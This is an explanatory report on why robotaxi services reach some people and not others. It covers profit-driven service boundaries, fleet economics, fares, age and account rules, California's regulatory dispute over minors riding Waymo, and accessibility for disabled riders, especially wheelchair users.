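In the basic version of the researchers' model, the company could not choose among ride requests by destination, and its cars spent 25.8 percent of their time repositioning empty. When the company could turn down trips based on where they ended, that share fell to 4.3 percent. Such refusals would annoy customers, and the researchers note that concern for service quality may limit them. But a service boundary has a similar effect, because it rules out in advance every trip to places from which the cars might come back empty.

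### Choosing roads to maximize profit

Companies don't publish how they draw their service boundaries. *Where Should Robotaxis Operate?* (Li and Zardini, 2026) describes how a profit-maximizing company could draw them by treating the choice as a mathematical problem.

The model represents the city as a network of intersections joined by road segments. The company decides which segments to equip for driverless cars, which trips to carry, and what routes to take, using only equipped segments. Each segment *e* has a profit *β* per passenger, equal to the fare for that stretch minus the running cost. The company aims to maximize the total of *β* × *y* over all segments, where *y* is the number of passengers on each segment.

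Several limits apply:

- The cost of equipping the chosen segments must stay within an infrastructure budget.
- The time the cars spend carrying passengers must stay within a budget of vehicle-hours, which depends on the size of the fleet.
- No segment can carry more traffic than it has room for.
- The company can't carry more people between two places than want to make the trip.
- Each trip must take a route that is no longer than a set travel time. This is a *path constraint*, meaning a rule about the whole route instead of a single road.

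The problem has no term that rewards coverage. The number of people who want to travel limits how many the company can carry, but there is no minimum, so a company that carries nobody from a neighborhood loses only the profit on those trips. The travel-time limit protects passengers from long detours, but it applies only to those the company picks up. If no route is quick enough, the company does not serve the trip.

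A city could use the same method to estimate what a coverage rule would cost the company, though Li and Zardini did not try this. It could add a rule that the company must serve, say, half of the requests from every district, and solve the problem again. The maximum profit would stay the same or fall, because the rule only removes options, and any drop would be the rule's cost to the company.

The test used trip records from New York City's taxi regulator for May 2024, with around 200,000 trips a day inside Manhattan. The company had 16,000 vehicle-hours a day and $600,000 for infrastructure. It did best by concentrating on the busiest corridors and leaving out some local streets.

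The choice of streets hardly varied from day to day. Li and Zardini solved the problem separately for each of the month's 31 days, and more than 90 percent of the segments that appeared in at least one solution appeared in over 25. A company can therefore equip a network once and use it for a long time, but ordinary daily changes in demand won't bring service to people who live outside it.

The researchers also varied the budgets for cars and for equipping roads. When cars were scarce, spending more on roads added little profit because there were too few cars to use them. When equipped roads were scarce, adding cars raised profit little. With plenty of both, street capacity became the limit. A company short of cars therefore has little reason to open new roads, which is consistent with the case of the neglected middle district.

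The Manhattan results are weaker evidence about neighborhoods than they may seem, because the records give only the taxi zone where each trip began and ended, not the address. Li and Zardini placed all the trips from each of 63 zones at a single intersection near its middle, so a side street that nobody uses as a through route could not earn anything, even if hundreds of people on it wanted rides. Some of the gaps in the network come from this simplification.

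A second problem is that the records include only trips people took, not trips they wanted but didn't take. If drivers avoided a neighborhood in 2024, demand there would look low, and a company planning from the data would avoid it too. This may not matter much in Manhattan, which has so many taxis, but it could matter a lot in a spread-out city where people gave up on taxis long ago.

Li and Zardini also left out empty repositioning, waiting and time of day, which they consider more relevant to daily operations than to network planning. But Waymo's cars drive almost half their miles empty, and counting those miles would probably make places far from the center look less profitable.

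#### Left turns as a stand-in for risk

Li and Zardini then added a safety rule that limited how many left turns the whole fleet could make in a day. Left turns across oncoming traffic are difficult for driverless cars because other vehicles can block the view and the car has to predict what approaching drivers will do. The map data did not show which intersections had a separate left-turn signal, so the researchers counted every left turn as risky.

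With a tight limit on left turns, the company served far fewer trips and lost much of its profit. As the limit loosened, trips and profit recovered, then leveled off once the cars could make all the left turns that were useful.

A fleet-wide limit on left turns works like a fee on each turn, because a turn used for one trip is not available for another. The limit therefore most affects trips that earn little per turn. Suppose three trips compete for a few remaining turns. One earns $12 and needs three turns, or $4 a turn. Another earns $3 and needs one turn. A third earns $3 and needs three turns, or $1 a turn. If everything else is equal, the company drops the third trip first because it earns the least per turn.

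Real safety limits could have the same effect. The cheapest way for a company to reduce its cars' exposure to hard roads is to drop the hard trips that earn the least. It may spend months on the engineering needed for a five-way junction on the way to an airport, but leave a similar one closed in a quiet, low-income district. The published results give only totals for Manhattan, so they don't show which neighborhoods lost trips under the left-turn limit.

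### Dividing an area that already has service

In research on fleets, "zone" can also mean the part of a territory assigned to one group of vehicles, which is easy to confuse with a service area. Lin, Hua and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide a territory into such zones in *On-Demand Service Zone Design for Energy-Constrained Spatial Queueing Systems*. Each group of vehicles stays in its own zone, and every place with customers must belong to one, so the method can't leave a neighborhood out.

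The vehicles in the study were mobile chargers for electric cars, inspection drones and cleaning robots, not robotaxis. In one experiment with Toronto data, 24 mobile chargers served 27 places, either as a single shared territory or divided into two, three or four separate parts. Dividing the territory lowered profit when demand was light, because customers in one part could go unserved while a vehicle sat idle in the next. It raised profit when demand was heavy, because vehicles stayed close to their customers and spent less time traveling between jobs.

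These results might help a robotaxi company decide whether to keep some cars in one part of its service area during rush hour. They don't support keeping the service area small, because Lin and colleagues never considered leaving customers out.

### What cheaper and more numerous cars would change

Robotaxis are still expensive. According to Smith and Wansley, one of Waymo's chief executives said in 2024 that the equipment on a car could cost as much as $100,000. Baidu says it can make an entire robotaxi for less than $30,000.

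The price of a car matters most in places like the middle district. If a car lasts for 20,000 hours of service, a $100,000 car costs $5 an hour and a $30,000 car costs $1.50. A car in the middle district makes $4.50 an hour before the company pays for the car, so the company would lose 50 cents an hour with the $100,000 car but make $3 an hour with the $30,000 one. A car in the outer district makes nothing even before the company pays for it, so cheaper vehicles alone would not help that district.

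Cutting running costs would help. These include the cost of remote staff, cleaners and mechanics, and one robotaxi company employed 1.5 operations workers per car in November 2023. If running costs fell from $1.20 to $0.90 a mile, a trip in the outer district would make $3, or $4.50 an hour, and the company might begin to serve the district.

Lower running costs would not give the outer district higher priority. Every car drives 15 miles in an hour, with or without passengers, so each would save $4.50 an hour in any district. A car would then make $16.50 an hour in the center, $9 in the middle district and $4.50 in the outer district. The center would still bring in $12 an hour more than the outer district, so while cars are scarce, the company would keep sending them to the center first.

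Models of whole cities differ somewhat on service to the outskirts. In *Regulating For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles for An Equitable Multimodal Transportation Network* (2023), cheaper cars led to more idle vehicles in both busy and quiet districts but widened the gap in service between them. In the model behind *Sharing economy in the era of full automation* (2026), people lend their private driverless cars to a ride-hailing platform when they don't need them. Empty cars also gathered in busy places in this model, but some outlying areas could still get good service because fewer travelers competed for the cars.

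#### The size of the company

Growth should help outlying neighborhoods in another way. Where there are few cars, the nearest one is likely to be far away, so pickups take longer and each car makes less money. That keeps more cars from coming. Ghili and Kumar (2021) examined this effect in *Spatial Distribution of Supply and the Role of Market Thickness*, using data on Uber, Lyft and a smaller competitor, Via, in New York City from July 2017 to December 2019.

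In their study of ride-hailing in New York, Ghili and Kumar could not observe people who wanted a ride and failed to get one. Instead they relied on the fact that most people who travel to a neighborhood also have to leave it. If a company drops off many more passengers in a neighborhood than it picks up, some of them probably could not get one of its cars back, or found it too expensive. This pattern appeared in less busy neighborhoods and was stronger for smaller companies. Ghili and Kumar estimated that a company needed between 3.29 and 3.64 million rides a month in New York before the outer areas' disadvantage disappeared. Lyft reached about that size in mid-2018.

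In early 2026 Waymo provided over 400,000 rides a week, or around 1.7 million a month, in all its cities. Even if that number has more than doubled since, the rides are spread across more than a dozen cities. New York is much larger than the cities Waymo serves, so those cities probably need fewer rides, but nobody has estimated the number for robotaxis.

Robotaxis might also reduce the bias toward busy areas because one company controls all the cars. A driver who avoids a quiet district makes pickups there longer for the remaining drivers but has no reason to care. The company has a reason, because it earns money from every car. In Ghili and Kumar's model, a company would prefer its cars to be spread more evenly than drivers spread themselves, though it would still favor dense areas. Uber can only encourage drivers to move by changing fares and pay, while Waymo can send a car. This is a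 good reason to expect fairer service inside a robotaxi zone than human drivers would provide, but it doesn't help people outside the zone, whom a Lyft driver could choose to pick up.

#### The exclusions most likely to remain

Exclusions caused by a shortage of cars are the most likely to fade. Companies should reach the remaining profitable districts as they buy more vehicles, then slightly less dense districts as vehicles get cheaper. But Phoenix still has gaps in service, so this expansion may be slow.

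Small towns will probably wait much longer. Suppose again that it costs $10 million a year to operate in a new market and that each trip makes $4.80, as in the center of the invented city. The company needs about 2.1 million trips a year to cover that cost, before paying for the cars. In a town of 50,000 people, that is over 40 trips a year per resident. If the cost fell to $1 million, around 4 trips each would be enough. One remote support center may be able to serve several cities, which would reduce the cost, but each town would still need somewhere nearby to charge and clean the cars.

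A few sparsely populated places may never be profitable at a fare their residents would pay. Rush hour will also remain a problem, because a car needed for only two hours a day has to cover its full cost in those two hours.

Larger fleets of the same vehicles would not help riders who need a ramp, and they might not help people who can't afford the fare. *Steering Autonomous Vehicles Toward Equity* (2023) modeled driverless ride-hailing in Atlanta and Los Angeles. Under most of its assumptions, the service meaningfully improved access to jobs and public amenities only if fares were less than half of what human-driven ride-hailing usually costs. A company with lower costs could charge that little, but it has no reason to while its cars are busy at higher fares.

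## Hours, pauses, fares and account rules inside the zone

People who live inside a robotaxi zone can ride only if the service is running when they want to travel, a car is available nearby, they can afford the fare and they have an account in their name.

### Hours

Waymo operates around the clock in all its service areas, according to its *Fully autonomous FAQs*, although safety concerns, severe weather, an app fault or a public health problem can interrupt service. Other robotaxi services started with shorter hours. Baidu's driverless cars in Wuhan ran from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. when rides began in August 2022, and Tesla's Austin service closed at midnight when it opened in June 2025.

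Cruise applied in November 2021 to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, and its permission took effect on June 2, 2022, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*. The permit covered only part of the city, from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., at speeds of up to 30 miles per hour, and Cruise could not run the cars in heavy rain or fog.

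Cruise could at first charge for rides only at night, so a bartender could pay for a ride home at 1 a.m. but a patient could not pay for one to a 10 a.m. clinic appointment. Night was arguably the more useful time to start, since buses run least often then. In August 2023, the CPUC let Cruise charge at all hours, on the same day that it approved Waymo. The DMV suspended Cruise less than three months later.

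### Pauses

A company can also suspend service in part of its zone. On June 8, 2025, during protests against immigration raids, people set fire to several Waymo cars in downtown Los Angeles. Waymo stopped serving downtown but kept running in the rest of its zone. Ahead of nationwide demonstrations on June 14, it suspended service throughout Los Angeles. Downtown residents therefore lost robotaxis for several days, while riders in Santa Monica may have been affected only on the 14th.

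When a district becomes difficult, some Uber drivers leave, while others stay for the higher fares. Waymo decides for its whole fleet, so its supply of cars can drop to zero at once. That happened across the Bay Area during the December 2025 power outage, which also disrupted public transit. People who needed a ride that night had fewer ways home than usual, and Waymo resumed service the next day.

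When CPUC staff asked about such disruptions in May 2026, Waymo described its incident teams, changes to operations and messages to riders. The CPUC accepted the answer without limiting how long a pause may last or requiring the company to arrange other transportation. Waymo's support staff can now send another Waymo when a trip breaks down partway, but that doesn't help when the whole fleet has stopped.

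Smith and Wansley want regulators to require robotaxi companies to keep a fleet large enough for emergencies. That would help in an evacuation, when many people need rides at once. But dead traffic lights caused the shortage in the 2025 outage, and they affected every car in the same way, so a fleet twice the size would have had twice as many cars stuck at intersections. A duty to have human-driven backup might do more in that kind of emergency.

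### Why there are too few cars at rush hour

Most shortages have a more ordinary cause. A company that owns its cars pays for them all day, even when demand is low, so it may not be worth buying extra cars that it needs only at rush hour.

Take the center of the invented city again, where a busy car makes $12 an hour. Suppose that each car costs $40 a day to own, which is roughly the price of a $100,000 car spread over seven years. The number of cars needed to serve everyone changes during the day:

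| Part of the day | Hours | Cars needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rush hour | 2 | 200 |
| Other busy hours | 4 | 150 |
| Rest of the day | 10 | 100 |
| Night | 8 | 40 |

If the company already has 150 cars, another 50 would work only during the two rush hours. Each would bring in $24 a day and cost $40, so the company doesn't buy them. Cars 101 to 150 work six hours a day and bring in $72 each, which is more than they cost. The most profitable fleet at this fare is therefore 150 cars, and a quarter of the people who want a ride at rush hour can't get one.

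The result depends heavily on what a car costs. A $30,000 car costs about $12 a day over seven years, and at that price the last 50 cars would pay for themselves. Parking and insurance would add to the $12, but cheap vehicles could still improve rush-hour service a lot in districts already inside the zone.

#### Waits at the edge

The quarter of riders who go without a car at rush hour are not a random sample, because riders near the zone's edge tend to be farther from a free car. If free cars are scattered at random over a large zone, with *d* of them per square mile, the nearest one is on average 1/(2√*d*) miles in a straight line from a rider well inside it. A rider on the boundary can draw cars from only half as much area, so the average distance is √2 times as long, or about 41 percent more. In a square corner of the zone, it is twice as long as in the interior.

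At 15 miles per hour, the average drive to the rider would be:

| Free cars per square mile | Middle of the zone | Edge | Corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 minutes | 2.8 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 1 in every 4 square miles | 4 minutes | 5.7 minutes | 8 minutes |

Real waits are longer because streets don't run in straight lines. The sum also understates waits at the edge, since companies keep their free cars near the places where they expect requests. Waits grow most at the edge when most cars are busy, and a car can't carry anybody during an eight-minute drive to a corner of the zone. The company can save that time by turning down requests far from any free car, which leaves a person at the edge without a ride even though the app's map still shows the address as covered.

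#### Cities where Uber sends the car

The shortage has a different effect in Austin and Atlanta, where people book Waymo's cars through Uber, because human drivers on the same app can take the trips that the robotaxis can't. The number of human drivers rises and falls with demand, and they cost Uber and Waymo nothing while they are at home. During a robotaxi shortage in Austin, most people can still get a ride with a human driver.

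Getting a human driver after requesting a robotaxi matters more to a blind rider with a guide dog, because human drivers often refuse the dog and the robotaxi was meant to avoid that problem. Riders are most likely to get a human driver at rush hour, when the only car nearby may have one.

### What a ride costs

The most detailed fare comparison comes from Obi, whose app compares ride prices. Obi simulated 94,348 ride requests in the San Francisco Bay Area between November 27, 2025 and January 1, 2026, according to Particle's *Tesla Undercuts on Robotaxi Price as Waymo Closes Gap*. The waits below are from the same article, and the fares are from Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026).

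| Service | Average fare | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla (with a safety driver) | $8.17 | 15.3 minutes |
| Lyft | $15.47 | 5.1 minutes |
| Uber | $17.47 | 3.2 minutes |
| Waymo | $19.69 | 5.7 minutes |

Before tips, Waymo's quoted fares were 13 percent higher than Uber's and 27 percent higher than Lyft's. The gap was wider in June 2025, when Obi first compared the services using nearly 90,000 San Francisco rides. Waymo then lowered its prices while Uber and Lyft raised theirs. An Uber customer who tips 13 percent pays about as much as a Waymo customer, who has no driver to tip.

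Tesla's fares may be low enough to help people with little money, but they are a poor guide to what a robotaxi will cost once the company wants a profit. They were 47 percent of Uber's average and 53 percent of Lyft's, close to the half-price mark below which driverless service meaningfully improved access in the model of Atlanta and Los Angeles. A person still sat in the driver's seat, so Tesla had not saved the driver's wages, and Axios thought it was probably subsidizing the rides. Tesla had between about 100 and 170 cars in the area.

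Public transit is far cheaper than any of them. A bus ride in San Francisco cost about $3 at the time. Someone commuting both ways 20 days a month would have paid about $120 by bus and $788 by Waymo at its average fare of $19.69. The Waymo total was roughly a quarter of the pre-tax pay of a full-time worker on the city's minimum wage. The fare covers the whole car, so four adults sharing an average-priced ride would pay under $5 each. Few people commute in groups of four, though, so for someone on a low wage Waymo is realistic mainly for an occasional trip, such as a late ride home or a heavy load of shopping.

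#### Fares that rise with demand

Average fares don't show when rides cost most. Uber, Lyft and Waymo raise fares when demand is high, while Obi found no such pattern at Tesla. Higher rush-hour fares can pay for more cars. In the invented center, the last 50 cars would break even if the rush-hour fare rose from $12 to $15.20, because each would then make $20 an hour for two hours.

Rather than buy more cars, the company could keep its 150 and raise the fare until a quarter of the riders give up. If that happened at $16, each car would make $22 an hour instead of $12. A competitor with spare cars might undercut it, but in a city with one robotaxi company the higher fare could last.

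Economists usually defend such pricing on the ground that when there aren't enough cars for everyone, a higher fare keeps them free for the people who value the trip most. But what people will pay also depends on how much money they have. A $4 increase may deter a cleaner who will lose an hour's pay by arriving late, but not a lawyer who could easily have walked. The cleaner can't wait for the fare to drop, because the shift starts at a fixed time.

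When fares are fixed, people compete for cars by waiting. Tesla's average wait was nearly three times Waymo's, but Tesla's small fleet probably accounts for most of that, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the flat pricing contributed. Still, a 15-minute average wait is hard on people with fixed shifts too. For low-income riders, the better remedy is more cars at rush hour, and higher fares help them only as far as the company spends the money on cars.

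Smith and Wansley would require fares to be *transparent*, so that people can see how the company sets them, and *rider-neutral*, so that they do not depend on who the rider is. They argue that Uber and Lyft can't push prices too far today because many customers could drive or take transit instead. Someone with no car and poor bus service has the least protection of this kind. A company that could recognize such a person from their trip history would have a reason to charge them more, and a rider-neutral rule would forbid that. Depending on its wording, the rule might also forbid discounts for low-income riders.

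### Phones, cards and guests

Smith and Wansley describe Waymo as open to anyone with a smartphone. A rider also needs a way to pay by phone, since nobody in the car can take cash. About 4 percent of American households have no bank account, and most of them are poor. Some could use a prepaid card, but they would have to set that up before their first ride.

People without a smartphone often ask a relative to order the car. Uber customers can request a ride for another adult without going along. Waymo lets account holders bring guests but tells them to accompany the guests for the whole ride, according to a version of its rider rules from when Phoenix was the only city with teen accounts. Under that rule, a woman in San Francisco could not send her father, who has a flip phone, to the dentist alone in a Waymo.

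The rule is reasonable because a passenger without the app has more trouble finding the right car, and Waymo can't easily reach that passenger if something goes wrong. But a phone line with a human operator could solve much of this and would open the service to many older people who have given up driving.

The walk to the car can also be an obstacle. A human driver can stop in a driveway when a passenger waves, but a robotaxi stops where its software finds a suitable place, which may be around the corner. Waymo's California riders can change the pickup or drop-off point in real time and sound the car's horn to find it, according to its safety plan. These features help most people, but someone who can walk only half a block still needs the car to stop within that distance.

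### Riders under 18

In most of the country, a teenager's access to a robotaxi depends on the city. When Waymo began accepting riders aged 13 to 17 in Nashville in September 2026, Phoenix was the only other market that did, according to Williams (*Local Waymo service now available to teens ages 13-17*). Waymo's list has since grown to eight cities: Phoenix, Nashville, San Antonio, Dallas, Houston, Tampa, Orlando and Miami. A parent has to invite the teenager from the parent's account, so a family needs two smartphones and a parent who already uses the service.

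Younger children have to ride with an adult, and Waymo does not provide car seats. A parent who drops a toddler at daycare on the way to work therefore has to carry the seat around all day or find somewhere to leave it.

No California city is on the teen list. The CPUC's 2020 rules require robotaxi companies to ensure that only adults can charter the cars, but parents have ordered rides for their children anyway. On March 27, 2026, the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), whose members include Uber and Lyft drivers, filed a complaint asking the CPUC for financial penalties, new requirements and a suspension of Waymo's California permit.

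Waymo admits that minors have ridden alone in its cars. It argues that the rule stops minors from chartering a car but not from riding in one that an adult chartered, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Assigned Commissioner's Scoping Memo and Ruling* (2026). The 2020 decision containing that rule also bars minors from traveling alone "regardless of whoever chartered the vehicle," according to Local News Matters' *Complaint says Waymo violated state permit by transporting unaccompanied minors* (2026). Waymo had asked the commission to change the rule, and the commission refused. That request weakens Waymo's current argument, because the company would have had little reason to make it if the rule already allowed these rides.

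Waymo also raises the defense of "unclean hands," the principle that people can't seek relief over a wrong they share in. It argues that the union can't complain on behalf of ride-hailing drivers because those drivers have a record of carrying unaccompanied minors against the CPUC's rules. That may weaken the union's claim that its members have lost business unfairly, but it doesn't settle whether Waymo broke the rule.

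The complaint case can't produce a new rule for teenagers, because the CPUC makes policy in its separate rulemaking. The question there is what extra qualifications, reporting and safety measures a company should need before carrying minors alone. Baker's September proposal left that question for a later decision. The last briefs in the complaint case are due on December 23, so a ruling should come by late February 2027 if the schedule holds. A suspension would also take the service away from adult riders, including the blind Californians whose organizations supported Waymo's expansion.

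#### The cost of checking ages

The Service Employees International Union (SEIU) wants a hearing on whether Waymo took all reasonable measures to keep minors out. The obvious stricter measure is to check identity documents. When the CPUC put a similar question to ride-hailing companies in 2016, Uber argued that checking everyone's ID could shut people without one out of an affordable way to travel. Its answer, an exhibit in SEIU's *Appendix to Complaint* (2026), cited a 2006 study which estimated that as many as 11 percent of American citizens had no government-issued photo ID. They were more often old, poor or members of minorities.

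The basic problem is real even with lighter enforcement, although Uber had an interest in avoiding the work and the 11 percent figure is now 20 years old. Uber deactivated accounts it believed belonged to minors until the holder produced photo ID. Waymo has told the CPUC that it uses age requirements at sign-up, detection inside the car and penalties for breaking its terms. If detection flags a 19-year-old who looks 16, that rider may also have to prove their age. This will be harder for someone without a driver's license, and lacking one is common among people who need rides.

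Christine Harada, the commissioner in charge of the complaint, noted in August that no one had raised environmental or social justice issues in it. Both sides are arguing over teenagers' safety and drivers' income, so no one in the case represents the adults whom a strict ID check would exclude.

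## Accessible vehicles and human-driven substitutes for disabled riders

Some adults who live in the service area, have an account and can pay the fare still can't ride because of a disability. For others, a disability is the best reason to take a robotaxi. Riders with guide dogs don't have to worry that a driver might refuse the dog, but wheelchair users lose the help a driver might have given in lifting the chair into the trunk.

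### Blind riders

Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo, included blind passengers in its plans early on. In 2012 it invited Steve Mahan, a former head of the Santa Clara Valley Blind Center, to ride with a safety driver. In 2015 Mahan became the project's first passenger to ride on public roads without one, Kagan-Kans recounts.

The clearest advantage of a robotaxi is that it stops for the rider. Guide dogs are one reason that ride-hailing trips fall through, but nearly half of the riders who used a cane or a sighted guide also reported dropped trips in the survey that Kagan-Kans cites. Claire Stanley, who has some vision, described noticing a car drive past without stopping, after which the app announced that it was looking for a new driver. Waymo riders don't have to mention a service animal when they book, and they can take extra time to settle it in the car.

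Robotaxis can also give disabled riders more privacy. Anna Zivarts, a low-vision writer who expected to dislike them, wrote in 2024 about the relief of traveling by car without having to explain the trip to anyone.

Blind riders lose the driver's help at the start and end of the trip. *Light My Way* (2025), a study of how to help visually impaired people get out of automated vehicles, reviewed earlier interviews and workshops. Most visually impaired participants were enthusiastic about the cars but doubted that companies would really design for them. They needed nonvisual information throughout the trip, from finding the car to learning why it had stopped.

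Waymo has built features to help with most of these steps. Waymo's *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026), the filing that contains its California safety plan, describes an app that works with screen readers, a chime that riders can trigger to find the car, and a compass that guides them toward it with vibrations. Riders can also turn on audio that tells them, for example, why the car is yielding. If riders still can't find the car, a support agent can look through its cameras and talk them toward it.

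These are sensible replacements, but only about half of the blind and low-vision riders in the American Foundation for the Blind's report called their ride fully accessible. A rider can use a chime to find roughly where the car is, but not to detect a parked bicycle blocking its door. An agent watching through cameras can spot the bicycle, but the rider has to reach the agent first, while the car waits at the curb.

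Researchers still know little about which aids work best for blind riders. According to *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025), most earlier findings came from imagined rides or from simulations that relied heavily on vision. Voice had proved effective, but there was little evidence that adding vibration helped much. Robotaxi companies now have blind customers making real trips, so they could test these aids better than a laboratory can.

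### Deaf riders and people who need an arm

Deaf riders lose less than any other group of disabled riders. They may miss a human driver's call asking where they are standing. With Waymo, they set the pickup point in the app and can reach support by chat or email as well as by phone. Problems arise where the car relies on sound. When it detects that a passenger has left something behind, it plays a message through its outside speakers and sends a notification to the passenger's phone. A deaf rider will miss the message but will probably get the notification, unless the forgotten item is the phone.

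Among riders who can physically board, those who need an arm to lean on lose the most. Waymo's app has a setting that reduces walking, even if the car has to take a longer route, and makes the car much less likely to stop across the street. The app also warns riders about a long walk before they book. These features don't help someone who needs a steady hand on icy steps, or a person with dementia who might not recognize the right building.

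That kind of help is informal in an ordinary taxi, and many drivers never offer it. A willing driver can give it in a minute or two, but a robotaxi company would have to send somebody.

### Folding and power wheelchairs

Some wheelchair users can *transfer*, or move from the wheelchair to a car seat, with or without help. They can ride in a robotaxi if they can also get the chair into the car. Someone who can walk a few steps may be able to fold it and put it in the trunk. Someone who can't stand may have to take the wheels off a light chair and pull the frame in across the seat. Many wheelchair users who drive do this every day, but it takes strength and practice. A rider without that strength needs a companion to load the chair into a robotaxi, whereas an Uber driver might load it for them.

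Seat height also matters, because sliding across from a wheelchair is easier than climbing up. Tesla has pointed out that the seat of its two-person Cybercab is close to wheelchair height.

People who use large power wheelchairs usually have no such option. Girnus (2026) reported in *As Waymo expands fleet, some wheelchair users will be left at curb* that Kelsey Maurine Brickl, the activist who tried to halt Waymo's Nevada rollout, uses a prescribed chair that weighs 388 pounds. The chair does not fold, and Brickl can't move to a car seat, so even a sedan with a huge trunk would be no use.

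Brickl's attempt to book a ride from the Las Vegas airport to the Strip shows how limited the alternatives are. One company quoted $373 each way. Another would have charged $254 but accepted wheelchairs only up to 300 pounds, so even a vehicle with a ramp may be unable to take a particular wheelchair. Brickl and her husband changed hotels and paid $1,000 for a package that included the airport transfer.

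### Getting a wheelchair into a car and holding it there

The first problem is the ramp. The US Access Board, which writes federal accessibility guidelines, sets a limit for bus ramps of one inch of rise for every six inches of length. The ramp therefore gets longer quickly as the floor gets higher:

| Height of the vehicle's floor | Ramp length from the street | Ramp length from a 6-inch curb |
|---|---|---|
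| 10 inches | 5 feet | 2 feet |
| 13 inches | 6.5 feet | 3.5 feet |
| 20 inches | 10 feet | 7 feet |

A wheelchair needs several feet of clear sidewalk beyond the end of a vehicle's ramp. A robotaxi with a ramp would need different pickup software, because a spot that suits a passenger on foot may have a tree or a parked scooter where the ramp should land.

Federal specifications for small accessible vehicles call for a doorway with 56 inches of height above the ramp, since a person in a power wheelchair sits higher than a person in a car seat. With a floor 13 inches off the ground, the top of the doorway would be 69 inches up. The roof would bring the vehicle to about six feet, compared with just over five feet for Waymo's Jaguar.

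Inside the vehicle, a wheelchair needs a clear space of at least 30 by 48 inches, plus room to turn. A rider who enters through a side door has to turn to face forward. A rear door avoids that turn, but the rider then boards from the roadway, where the ramp can't start from the raised curb.

#### Straps and belts

Next, someone has to fasten the wheelchair to the vehicle. The usual method uses four straps, two in front and two behind, that run from the floor to strong points on the wheelchair's frame. The driver crouches to hook and tighten each one. In the standard American crash test for wheelchairs, the sled decelerates at about 20 times gravity. At that rate, a 388-pound chair pulls forward with nearly 7,800 pounds of force, not counting its occupant.

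The rider also needs a lap and shoulder belt. The lap belt has to lie low across the hips, which often means threading it inside the wheelchair's armrests. Many people who use power wheelchairs can't do this themselves. A car can detect that the belt is buckled, but the belt may still be lying over an armrest.

A wheelchair can sometimes be secured without a driver's help. People who drive from their wheelchairs often use a docking station, a latch in the floor that grips a bolt under the chair. This works in a private van because the owner matches the latch to one chair. A public fleet would need wheelchairs to have a common fitting, and few have one.

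Some city buses let a wheelchair user ride facing the rear against a padded panel, without straps. This works because buses are heavy and seldom stop violently. A car can stop much harder, so in a car the panel would have to withstand a crash.

Wheelchair users also need a way out of a robotaxi in an emergency. If the car loses power or catches fire, a rider whose wheelchair is held by four straps may be unable to reach any of them. An automatic system would have to release the wheelchair and lower the ramp even when the rest of the car has failed.

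#### Why the battery gets in the way

Companies that convert gasoline minivans for wheelchairs usually cut out the floor and weld in a lower one, moving the fuel tank and exhaust pipes if necessary. That lowers the ramp and adds headroom without raising the roof. Most electric cars have a battery under the floor, in a sealed case that fills the space between the wheels and often helps stiffen the body, so converters can't cut into it. According to Streetsblog, these bulky batteries interfere with ramps just as fleets are going electric.

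Suppose an electric car has 6 inches of clearance under a 5-inch-thick battery, with 2 inches of structure on top. Its floor is then 13 inches above the ground, as in the middle row of the table. A ramp from the curb would be quite manageable at that height, but the designer would mostly have to make the vehicle taller, which adds wind resistance and shortens its range, or fit a smaller battery, which means more frequent returns to the depot. Both options cost money.

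### The fleets in late 2026

The main American models compare as follows:

| Vehicle | Status | Body | Can a person ride seated in a wheelchair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's Jaguar I-PACE | In service | Electric SUV with hinged doors | No |
| Waymo's Ojai | In service | Electric van with sliding doors | No |
| Zoox's vehicle | In service | Designed as a robotaxi, with no driver's controls | No |
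| Tesla Model Y | In service | Compact electric SUV | No |
| Tesla Cybercab | In service | Two seats and no steering wheel | No |
| Tesla's accessible model | In development | Not announced | Planned |

Waymo opened its Ojai van to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in August 2026 (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*). The van's sliding doors and low, flat floor should make transfers easier than in the Jaguar. The CPUC's August 14 approval covered both the Ojai and the new territory, but staff did not consider whether the vehicle should have a ramp.

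Zoox had more design freedom than any other company in the table. Its vehicle has no windshield wipers, rear-view mirrors or speedometer, as CPUC commissioner Matthew Baker noted in the September proposal on robotaxi rules. It also has no driver's seat, so Zoox's engineers could have used that space for a wheelchair.

Tesla made the most definite promise. A senior policy adviser told the July hearing in Washington that the company was developing a self-driving vehicle for wheelchair users in Texas, according to *特斯拉正开发轮椅无障碍自动驾驶汽车* (2026), an account of Wired's reporting by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Tesla gave no launch date, and its vehicles have often taken years to get from announcement to production. Since the fall of 2025, its robotaxi app has had an accessible-ride button that sends people to other local providers.

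Meanwhile, Tesla has put another inaccessible model, the Cybercab, on the road. It had started offering rides in the car by early September (Moon 2026, *Tesla starts offering Cybercab robotaxi rides*).

In September 2023, Cruise presented a wheelchair-accessible version of the Origin, a purpose-built robotaxi, and planned to test it on a closed course. The following month, California suspended Cruise's permit, and General Motors shelved the Origin in 2024. Public pilots, such as one in rural Minnesota, have fitted self-driving equipment to minivans that have ramps and an attendant on board to help. In China, Baidu's RT6 robotaxi has electric sliding doors and a flat floor, which should help riders who can transfer from a wheelchair to a seat.

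### Booking a van with a human driver

Waymo arranges a wheelchair-accessible vehicle (WAV) with a human driver for people who can't ride in its driverless cars. In California, these are ordinary accessible vans that belong to a partner company. People with other mobility needs may also book one, including riders who can transfer to a car seat but can't load a folding wheelchair.

How a rider gets a van depends on the city, according to Waymo's *Wheelchair-accessible vehicles*, a page on its help site:

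| Area | How to get a van |
|---|---|
| San Francisco and Los Angeles | Turn on a setting in the app, then request a car as usual |
| Phoenix | Call Waymo's support staff, who order one |
| Las Vegas | Call one of three local taxi companies |

The first arrangement is the closest to ordinary service, and riders can call the driver through the app before pickup. In Las Vegas, Waymo provides only publicly available phone numbers, though this may satisfy Nevada's rules. The page has no instructions for Waymo's other cities, such as Dallas, Miami and Denver.

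The van service requires riders to be at least 18. Waymo accepts teenagers in Phoenix, so a 15-year-old there may be able to ride alone in a driverless car while a classmate who uses a power wheelchair can't book the van.

Drivers help passengers in and out, secure the wheelchair and fasten the belt. They won't leave the vehicle for long, for example to sign a passenger in at a hospital. This is still much more help than a driverless car provides, and some people would choose the van for that reason alone, though its availability is a weakness.

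#### Why a few vans mean long waits

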